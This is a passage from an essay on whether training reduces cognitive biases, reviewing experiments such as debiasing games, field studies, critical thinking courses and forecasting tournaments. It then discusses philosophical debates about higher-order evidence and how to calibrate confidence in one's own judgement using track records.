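The simplest kind of training is to tell people about a bias. In 2017 Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg explained the truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, to some participants and asked them to avoid it. The warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues had found in 1996 that warnings did not stop anchoring either.

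A person can learn from a warning which way she is likely to err, but not by how much. If she half believes a statement she has heard before, she can't tell how much of her belief comes from the repetition, so she doesn't know how much to adjust. She also has to remember the warning when she needs it.

### An hour of play

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested more ambitious training, funded by an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 243 people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both taught three biases, including the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Players searched for a missing neighbour, made decisions designed to bring out the biases, and then learned how biased they had been. A second experiment, with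 238 people, covered anchoring, errors due to representativeness, and the tendency to assume that other people think as we do.

In the first experiment, bias scores fell by 46% immediately after the game and were still 35% lower eight weeks later. The video reduced them by 19% immediately and by 20% at eight weeks. In the second experiment, the reductions after twelve weeks were 24% for the game and 19% for the video. Even the game in the first experiment left about two thirds of the original bias after eight weeks.

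The video was better at teaching people about biases. Viewers' scores on a test of recognising biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' scores rose from 36 to 59. Yet the players became less biased than the viewers. Being able to name a bias evidently doesn't mean a person will avoid it, and the players' practice and personal feedback may have made the difference.

The evidence on transfer is less clear. The first game taught three of the six types of confirmation bias question in the test, but players also improved on the other three. Eight weeks later, their improvement was at least as large on the types the game had not taught. Morewedge and colleagues took this as a sign that the training generalised. But they had no untrained group, and people who take similar tests three times may improve through familiarity, which would raise scores on both taught and untaught types. The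 difference between the game and the video is more reliable evidence, because both groups took the same tests.

### A test that students didn't know was a test

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested the first game on business students in Paris. In one of their ordinary classes, the students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race despite the risk of engine failure. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986, when it broke apart. The payoffs favoured racing, but a student who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail at the temperature on race day. Nobody told the students that the case was connected to the game.

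Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the worse choice, to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. This difference of 13 percentage points on a new kind of problem is better evidence of transfer than most studies offer, but most of the trained students still chose to race.

The accepted manuscript reports that trained students were 29% less likely to race. The abstract of the journal version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gives 19%, which matches the percentages above (13.4 / 72.2 ≈ 0.19).

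The main weakness is that the students chose their own training dates. More careful students may have signed up earlier, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this difference and separately analysed the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case. Among them, 50% of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, although the group was small.

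It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Among the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, nine points fewer than in the untrained group. By my calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points either way, so the data from these students alone can't establish that the training still worked. The researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that their result comes from a single field experiment.

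### Explaining one rule

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, tested whether a few sentences can change a person's first thought. They explained to some participants, but not others, why the tempting answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem is wrong. Participants then answered similar problems twice, first in a hurry and then without time pressure, as in De Neys's other experiments.

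In their second study, trained people got about 62% of the later problems right, compared with 12% for untrained people. When answering in a hurry, the trained people got 54% right and the untrained people 11%, so the training had changed people's intuitions. In a third study, the improvement lasted at least two months. Kahneman's remark about educating intuition seems too pessimistic for a problem this narrow. Even so, 32% of the trained people in the second study gave wrong answers throughout, as did 44% in the first, which used a shorter explanation.

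Repeating the training helps. *Boosting debiasing* describes training 120 adults on the bat-and-ball problem, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. Most solved the problems after one session, and almost everyone benefited after a second session within a week. The effects lasted two months. Repeated training probably comes closest to eliminating errors on the trained tasks, but the researchers tested the same three kinds of problem they had taught.

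*Debiasing System 1* (2022) applied the method to base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, and *Debiasing thinking among non-WEIRD reasoners* extends it beyond Western volunteers with a base-rate version for the Himba, a non-industrialised people in Namibia. A short training session removed the bias in most participants, although people with more schooling gained more. If a short explanation is enough, people probably already had most of the necessary logic and didn't see that it applied. So a bias can be common across very different societies without being permanent in individuals.

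There is less evidence that such short lessons help with other problems. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* reports that a brief online course on three biases improved scores on a general test of reflective thinking. But participants took the test immediately after the course, which ended by telling them to reflect.

### A semester of practice

A much longer follow-up comes from a university course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a critical thinking course with 284 students in other philosophy courses. The critical thinking course taught five rules, each with a rhyme such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses." Students first agreed to a rule in an easy case, then spent the rest of the semester learning to spot harder cases where it applied, with problems on different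 rules mixed together.

In the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one example, a country passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. The facts in these questions gave little or no support, so low ratings are better. The table shows average ratings by the students who were tested again, with new questions, 16 months after the course.

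| Mistake | Trained, before the course | Trained, 16 months after | Untrained, 16 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Ignoring regression toward the mean | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Letting money already spent decide what to do next | 4.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The fifth rule was about the gambler's fallacy, where students did well from the start and had little room to improve.

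These effects are large, and Bishop and colleagues note that they lasted longer than is typical in debiasing research. But the trained students later lost about half of their improvement on inferring causes, where they had reached 2.3 by the end of the course. Only 28 of the 113 trained students answered the final survey, and perhaps the most interested ones were more likely to reply. Each test had only one question per rule, and the format never changed. Students had also chosen their own courses.

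To check whether training had taught students to reject everything, Bishop and colleagues included two conclusions that the facts supported reasonably well. Trained students rated these slightly lower than other students did, but the difference was far too small to explain the results in the table, so they had learned to reject bad arguments specifically.

### Years in a market

Traders get years of practice without a teacher. In 2003 the economist John List published an experiment at a sports card show, where he gave people one of two collectible items and offered to swap it for the other. As in the Hadza study, a swap rate of about half would mean that ownership made no difference. Dealers swapped 45% of the time and ordinary visitors 23%. Visitors who traded often swapped about as much as the dealers, while those who traded rarely swapped only 7% of the time.

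In a 2004 paper, List found that experienced traders showed little or no endowment effect for mugs and chocolate bars, so their resistance extended beyond the goods they dealt in. This may be because people who don't get attached to things are more likely to become traders. List later tested this by having randomly chosen people gain trading experience, and reported that the experience itself weakened the effect.

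This seems to conflict with the findings on the Hadza, who showed the endowment effect only in the camps near tourists. If both results hold, a little contact with markets may encourage the effect, while a lot may remove it.

Market experience doesn't protect people from every related bias. In 2005 List and Michael Haigh tested professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade on a series of favourable bets. People usually bet less when they see the result of each round than when they see several results at once, apparently because frequent results make small losses more noticeable. The traders showed this tendency more strongly than students did.

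### Scored practice in forecasting

Forecasting offers something that most jobs lack, which is a clear record of being right or wrong. Between 2011 and 2015, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran a team of volunteers in a tournament funded by the American government. The volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events, and the researchers scored each forecast once the outcome was known. The measure was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

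(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so low scores are better.

The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in ideas such as starting from base rates and averaging several estimates. In each of the four years, the trained volunteers scored about 6% to 11% better than the untrained ones. This effect is much smaller than the game's, but it is more convincing evidence of transfer because the forecasters were predicting real events over many months.

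The best forecasters did much better. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe asking one group whether the Syrian government would fall within three months, and another whether it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%, as if the extra three months hardly mattered. The top forecasters, whom the researchers called superforecasters, gave 15% and 24%. If the risk is constant, a 15% chance over three months implies 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, over six. As a group, the superforecasters came close to that, though they still allowed too little for the extra time. But the researchers had picked them because they forecast well, so the result doesn't show that practice would do the same for everyone.

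Calibration may not carry over to other subjects either. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters judged the chance of rain very accurately but were overconfident about general knowledge.

### What the reviews conclude

Individual studies can make training look more effective than it is, because successful training is easier to publish. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched for studies that had checked whether the effects of training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to different tasks. They found only 12 adequate studies of lasting effects and one of transfer.

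*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Across the 41 trials combined in the meta-analysis, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations relative to control groups. If scores follow bell curves, a trained student would do better than an untrained one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

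Even this may overstate the benefits of training. Every trial either had design flaws that could have distorted its results or reported too little for the reviewers to tell, and there were some signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. Errors due to representativeness seemed hard to reduce. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an account for general readers by members of the team, adds that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge", although games worked better than lectures. Morewedge and Sellier both reported clear reductions in confirmation bias, so their game may be unusually good, or their study designs may have exaggerated its effect. A large randomised trial with an untrained group would help to settle this.

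Swaryandini and colleagues concluded that training can reduce errors on the tasks it targets, but that nobody yet knows whether it improves decisions outside the classroom. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a news article about the research, says that training can reverse erroneous thinking. That overstates an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, and the review does not support selling a course as a cure.

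### Do doctors need less bias or more knowledge?

Norman, who studies medical education, thinks that training doctors to avoid biases mostly misses the cause of their mistakes. Anyone who can read English knows enough to solve the Linda problem, so a wrong answer must come from how people think, whereas a doctor may get a diagnosis wrong because they don't know the disease. Norman cites an analysis that found most diagnostic errors came from inadequate knowledge.

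He also points out that experienced doctors rely more on intuition than novices do, so if intuition were the main source of error, doctors should get worse with experience. One review found biases in about 68% of the misdiagnoses it examined, but nobody knows how often the same habits of thought appear in cases that doctors get right.

To show that a supposed fallacy can be good medicine, Norman describes Rahim, who arrives at hospital after a car accident with signs of a collapsed lung and a ruptured spleen. Rahim can't be more likely to have both injuries than to have one of them. But Norman's colleagues estimated a 15% risk of death if doctors treat both, compared with 40% if they treat only the lung and 90% if they treat only the spleen. These estimates are a good reason to treat both injuries, but not to judge that he is more likely to have both than one.

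Norman's argument is strong for diagnosis, where a doctor can't consider a disease she has never heard of. It is weaker for the medical test problem that stumped the staff and students at Harvard, because the question supplied every number they needed.

Knowledge may also protect doctors against bias. In 2020 Sílvia Mamede and colleagues published an experiment with 91 junior doctors in Brazil, some of whom studied how to tell apart several diseases that cause similar symptoms. A week later, the researchers made one of these diseases easy to bring to mind and then presented cases of other diseases that resembled it. Doctors who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and the others scored 0.24. The attempt to mislead them lowered accuracy only among those who had not studied the diseases. So teaching medicine reduced a bias, though even the better group got most of the cases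 wrong.

Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin (2026), in *Can we train better medical intuition?*, argue for training doctors' intuitions directly, since doctors often have to decide quickly and with too much information. This is compatible with teaching medical knowledge, because a doctor's first thought will be better if she knows both the diseases and how common they are.

### Changing the procedure instead

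All these methods are meant to change the person, but changing the task is often easier. For example, stating a medical test problem in counts helps people without training.

Morewedge and colleagues describe a similar fix for fuel economy. Most people would guess that replacing a car that does 34 miles per gallon with one that does 50 saves more fuel than going from 16 to 20. Over 100 miles, the first change saves 0.94 gallons (2.94 − 2.00) and the second saves 1.25 (6.25 − 5.00). If labels gave gallons per 100 miles, buyers could see this by subtracting. They would still be just as prone to misjudge miles per gallon, but they wouldn't need it to compare the savings.

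Other procedures work the same way. A hospital can tell every patient both the survival rate and the death rate, so nobody's choice depends on which one the surgeon mentions. People can also judge whether a statement is true when they first read it, which nearly eliminated the truth effect in some experiments.

Checklists are the best-known procedure of this kind, although most guard against forgetting rather than bias. In 2009 a study in eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once surgical teams began using a 19-item checklist. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant drop in deaths after they adopted checklists. A procedure only helps if people follow it, and they can tick the boxes without doing so.

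Changing a procedure has other limits. Somebody has to notice the problem and design a fix, which usually works in only one setting. Incentives can also backfire. When some Israeli nurseries began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Training has the advantage that people can use it anywhere, if it transfers. For a hospital or a government department, though, I think changing the procedure is usually the better first step, since it doesn't depend on finding or creating immune people.

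### What a course would have to show

Before a course could claim to make people immune to a bias, its teachers would need much stronger evidence than a lower average score.

- **A fair comparison.** Researchers would assign people at random to the course or to an equally long course on something else, and test both groups. In Boissin's two main studies, 7% and 22% of the untrained people were already solving the problems before the experimenters had explained anything, so a course can't take credit for everyone who passes.
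- **Unfamiliar problems.** The test would use new wording and new settings, and would come from someone with no visible connection to the course.
- **A long delay.** Researchers would retest people after a year or more and persuade nearly all of them to take part, including those who had lost interest.
- **Problems where the obvious answer is right.** These would catch people who have become suspicious of everything or now err in the opposite direction.
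- **Many problems for each person.** Researchers would report how many individuals made no errors, as well as the average.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If a woman has a probability *p* of making the error on each problem, her chance of getting *n* problems right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If she gets 30 right, her true error rate could still be almost 10%, because someone with an error rate of 9.5% would get 30 right about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1%, she would need to get about 300 right.

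A test that long would also be training. Some people given 50 bat-and-ball problems worked out the trick as they went, without any explanation. If the woman got all 300 right, researchers could not tell whether the course or the test was responsible unless they gave the same problems to people who had never taken the course.

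## How much should this lower one's confidence in one's own judgement?

Hardly anyone will take a 300-problem test, so most people have to decide how far to trust their own judgement without one. Someone may accept that most people err in a known way, and that introspection won't tell her whether she is an exception, yet still feel sure of an answer she has thought through. Philosophers disagree about whether she should feel less sure, and by how much.

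### Evidence about one's own thinking

If a new forecast predicts rain, a man who expected sun should become less confident, though his earlier reasoning was sound. He should also become less confident if he learns that he usually predicts better weather than he gets, because he then has reason to think he judged badly. The philosopher David Christensen contrasts these cases in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Higher-order evidence is evidence about the reliability of a person's thinking rather than about the question itself. Research on biases mostly provides this kind of evidence. The finding that 85% of students failed the Linda problem is not evidence about Linda, but it is evidence about how a reader is likely to answer.

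In Christensen's main example, a man is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. The other 20% are immune. He has seen videos of drugged people confidently defending absurd answers.

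Christensen thinks he should become much less confident even if he is in fact immune. If the question had been about the dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong for him to write the prescription without asking a colleague. He also can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is right and susceptible people get it wrong, since every susceptible person in the videos could make the same argument.

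The Brier score penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better. If 100 people take the drug, about 20 will be right. If all of them stay 95% sure of their answers, their average score is 0.72. If all of them drop to 20%, it is 0.16. The immune people do worse by doubting themselves (0.64 instead of 0.0025), but none of them can tell by introspection that they are immune.

Lack of oxygen at high altitude has a similar effect on real people. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes how the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Haldane always felt sure of his sanity at the time, and only afterwards realised that he could not have been sane. A pilot who works out her remaining fuel at high altitude therefore can't settle her doubts by noticing that she feels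 clear-headed, but she could settle them with an oxygen detector.

Findings about biases usually show which way people go wrong, so they don't give everyone the same reason for doubt. A reader who chose "bank teller" in the Linda problem has no reason to doubt her answer just because most students chose "feminist bank teller". The finding should worry only those who made the same choice as most students.

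### Does good reasoning keep its force?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses the example of a pilot named Aisha to compare the main positions. Her instruments strongly support her conclusion that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, but pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers think she should lower her confidence to match. "Steadfast" philosophers think she should stay confident, since her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. A third group thinks she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this, which is an odd combination.

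Adam Elga belongs to the first group. In 2007 he proposed that people who find that an adviser disagrees with them should be as confident of being right as they would have been before thinking the question through, given what they have since learned about the circumstances. For Aisha, this rule gives 50%.

Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of close horse races and have no reason to think either is the better judge. If one of them were entitled to be 70% sure she was right whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements she could conclude that she was the better judge without ever finding out which horses won. That is absurd, because she would be using her opinions to check those same opinions. Someone who tests herself for bias by asking whether her judgements seem right to her makes the same mistake.

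Thomas Kelly, whose definition of bias came up at the start, thinks this approach gives too little weight to the original evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines two equally able people with the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis 20% likely. One sees this, and the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, regardless of what the evidence supports. Splitting the difference can also make a belief count as reasonable when it comes from two mistakes. If the evidence supports 30% and the two people say 70% and 90%, they should settle on 80% under this rule, though neither had a good reason for such a high figure.

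Kelly's alternative is to count both the original evidence and the evidence about how well people have judged it. In his example, a mathematician proves a conjecture, but one colleague after another declares the proof unsound. She should become less sure, but a genuine proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to appreciate it doesn't cancel it. In 2005, Kelly had doubted that a colleague's opinion should count at all for someone who already had all the colleague's evidence.

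Christensen and Kelly differ over how much weight a person may give to reasoning she has grounds to distrust. Christensen says she must set it aside, at least to some extent, even if it was flawless. He reports that some people he has talked to about the drug say the man should be no more than 20% confident, others say he should stay fully confident, and the rest choose something in between.

Kelly seems right that someone who reasoned well is not in the same position as someone who reasoned badly. But his view is hard to use as advice, because the person who reasoned badly will think it tells her to stay confident too. He accepts that people can't be certain how well they have reasoned, which is why he thinks the mathematician should become somewhat less confident. Without an outside check, Elga's rule is safer to follow.

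The two sides mostly agree when a judgement can be checked. A woman who doubts her answer to the Linda problem can check it by counting. Counting doesn't rely on judging how well Linda fits a stereotype, which is the habit of thought under suspicion. The check therefore meets Christensen's demand for independent reasons, and Kelly would accept it even if it weren't independent.

### Calling other people biased

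People often use bias to explain why others disagree with them. Ballantyne's examples include the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, who argued about politics at length without agreeing. Putnam decided that Nozick's emotions kept him from seeing something important. Another philosopher, Richard Fumerton, wrote that he probably had more self-knowledge than many other academics, and so could partly discount their disagreement.

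Ballantyne replies that anyone who knows about the bias blind spot needs a reason to think herself unbiased, and that introspection can't provide one. Such a person is like the pilot without an oxygen detector. If she says that her opponents are biased because most people are, the same statistic applies to her.

Sometimes we do have an independent reason to discount an opinion. If a man at a school music contest insists that one boy played best, and we learn that he is the boy's father, we can discount his opinion whichever performance we preferred. Even then we should check whether anything offsets the bias, since the father might be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Ballantyne concludes that such clear cases are uncommon in the disputes people care about most, and that we should hold some of our controversial opinions less firmly.

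In his 2022 book *Bias*, Kelly adds that whom we call biased depends partly on what we already believe about the subject. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he argues that introspection is *necessarily* unreliable for detecting one's own biases, not just unreliable in humans. This fits his definition of a bias as a systematic departure from a standard. The standard often lies outside the mind. For example, a forecaster's predictions are judged by whether it rained, which she can't learn by examining her thoughts.

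Still, Kelly does not think everyone should give way to the doubts that disagreement raises. In *Bias Defended*, a reply to critics, he maintains that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist them. That may be true, but a person needs evidence from outside her own mind to find out which of the two she is.

### If all reasoning is suspect

An old objection holds that if human reasoning is unreliable, so is the reasoning that led psychologists to that conclusion, and we have no more reason to believe them than to believe ourselves. Mugg and Khalidi, in *The Bias Paradox*, ask how we could discover that we were irrational, since we would have to rely on our own reasoning to do it. The problem resembles much older forms of scepticism, which *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* traces to the recognition that people are imperfect thinkers.

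The research shows particular errors in particular directions, not that people reason badly about everything, which weakens the objection. Evidence of anchoring, for example, gives us no reason to distrust multiplication. People can also correct some errors while remaining fallible. An accountant who often misreads sevens as ones can find her mistakes by adding up the receipts again with a calculator, even though she is still prone to error.

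Psychologists checked their findings in much the same way. The conjunction rule has a one-line proof, so they did not rely on a feeling that "feminist bank teller" was the wrong answer. Anyone can redo the calculation for the Harvard medical test. Other researchers repeated the experiments, some of them hoping to see the effects disappear. Some effects, such as the certainty effect, appeared again in every country tested.

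Christensen and another philosopher, Katia Vavova, have also distinguished two rules that are easy to confuse. Under the first rule, people should give up any belief unless they have independent reason to trust the thinking behind it. This leads to doubting nearly everything, because every check relies on further thinking. Under the second, they should give up a belief when they have independent reason to think they went wrong. Research on biases provides this second kind of reason for some judgements but not others.

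The objection is partly right, because researchers have biases too, and these can shape what they report, as Kahneman's faith in the priming studies showed. But further research exposed that mistake without requiring unbiased psychologists. The objection is strongest where a finding rests on a few small studies, or where people dispute the standard that defines the error.

Philosophers disagree about whether people should become less confident when equally able people disagree with them. A rule that requires this therefore also requires its supporters to become less confident in the rule itself. Elga answers that a basic rule of this kind has to exempt itself. Christensen thinks it could be right to follow the rule even while doubting it. Neither is entirely satisfying, but an oxygen detector works whichever philosopher is right, so the practical cases don't depend on these answers.

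### Reading one's own record

For most judgements, the best available check on one's confidence is a record of past predictions and how they turned out. Suppose a woman writes down 100 predictions that she feels 90% sure of, and 75 come true. When she next feels 90% sure of a similar prediction, she should put its probability at 75%.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap. If her judgements were right 90% of the time, the chance of getting 75 or fewer right out of 100 would be about one in 77,000. Her true rate is probably between about 66% and 83%.

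The correction matters when she acts on her confidence. At 90%, risking $5 to win $1 looks sensible, since she expects to gain 40 cents per bet (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $5). At 75%, she should expect to lose 50 cents per bet.

The record is useful only if she writes down each prediction before she knows the outcome and counts all of them. The predictions also have to be fairly independent. A hundred predictions about one election could all fail together, so she would learn much less from them than from a hundred about different events. She also can't assume that the 75% applies to other subjects, or to predictions she feels 60% sure of.

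A better-calibrated person isn't necessarily better informed. If she is well calibrated, about a quarter of the predictions she makes with 75% confidence will still be wrong. She can use her record to judge how much to rely on those predictions, but not to identify the wrong ones in advance.

### Combining a group's results with one's own

Someone with no track record should base her estimate of her own accuracy on how well similar people do. Suppose people like her get a certain kind of judgement right 70% of the time. Before she has made any, 70% is the best estimate of her own rate, however able she feels. If she then gets 45 out of 50 right, her observed rate is 90%, but 50 is a fairly small sample, and people who do unusually well in a small sample have often been lucky.

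We can combine the two by treating the group's result as a number of judgements she has already made. If we count it as 20 judgements, 14 of them right, her expected rate is

(14 + 45) / (20 + 50) = 59 / 70 ≈ 84%.

The weight of 20 should depend on how much people differ. If everybody's true rate is close to 70%, hers probably is too, and the group's result deserves a lot of weight. If people vary widely, it says little about her. A standard formula sets the weight at

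*m*(1 − *m*) / *s*² − 1,

where *m* is the group's average rate and *s* is the standard deviation of people's true rates. With *m* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.1, this gives 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20. The table shows how the answer changes.

| Standard deviation of people's true rates | Weight of the group's result | Expected rate after getting 45 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 83 judgements | 78% |
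| 10 percentage points | 20 judgements | 84% |
| 20 percentage points | about 4 judgements | 88% |

As her record grows, the weight matters less. If she got 450 of 500 right, then with a weight of 20 her expected rate would be 89%, almost the same as her record of 90%. She can come to see herself as an exception, but her estimate should move away from the average only as fast as her results justify.

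Choosing which group's error rate to apply to oneself is harder than doing the calculation. In the plainer version of the Linda problem, graduate students with statistical training made the error less than half as often as untrained undergraduates, so someone with the same training should start from the graduate students' rate. But a reader who keeps narrowing the group to clever and careful people, and decides by introspection that she belongs in it, is again relying on the judgement she set out to check.

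### When a correction causes an error

Correcting for a bias one doesn't have creates a bias. A man who is right 90% of the time when he says 90% might read that most people are overconfident and start saying 75%. His average Brier score would rise from 0.09 to 0.1125, which is worse. If a woman who says 90% but is right 75% of the time made the same change, her score would improve by the same amount, from 0.21 to 0.1875.

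Someone without a record of his past accuracy should therefore adjust his confidence according to how likely he is to be overconfident. Suppose that when people like him feel 90% sure, two thirds of them are right 75% of the time and the rest are right 90% of the time. He should then say 80%, the average of the two rates weighted by how common they are. This is slightly wrong for everyone, but it avoids the larger errors that come from correcting fully or not at all.

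A bias can also change direction with the question. The students whom Kahneman and Tversky discussed in their reply to Gigerenzer were too sure of each answer but underestimated their overall score. If they had lowered that estimate after hearing that people are overconfident, they would have made it less accurate. Before correcting for a bias, a person needs to know that the finding applies to the kind of question she is answering.

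The woman who learned to say 75% when she felt 90% sure can also correct twice for the same bias, by lowering the 75% again the next time she reads about overconfidence. Instead, she should start a new record of how often she is right when she says 75%, and change her habit again only if she is right much more or less often than that.

Ballantyne notes that the common advice to consider the opposite of what one believes sometimes backfires. The harder people try to follow it, the more they can convince themselves that they were right, perhaps because they find it difficult to think of many counterarguments and take the difficulty as a sign that few exist. People can also overcorrect for bias in others, since some experiments have found that they overestimate how biased others are. A manager who discounts every colleague's advice as self-interested may ignore good advice.

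Sometimes a person can't correct for a bias she knows she has. Christensen describes someone who learns from a psychologist that she underrates people with certain accents, and that any attempt to compensate will fail. Ballantyne suggests borrowing practices from institutions in such cases. A judge with a stake in a case hands it to another judge, without first having to work out how much the stake would have swayed her.
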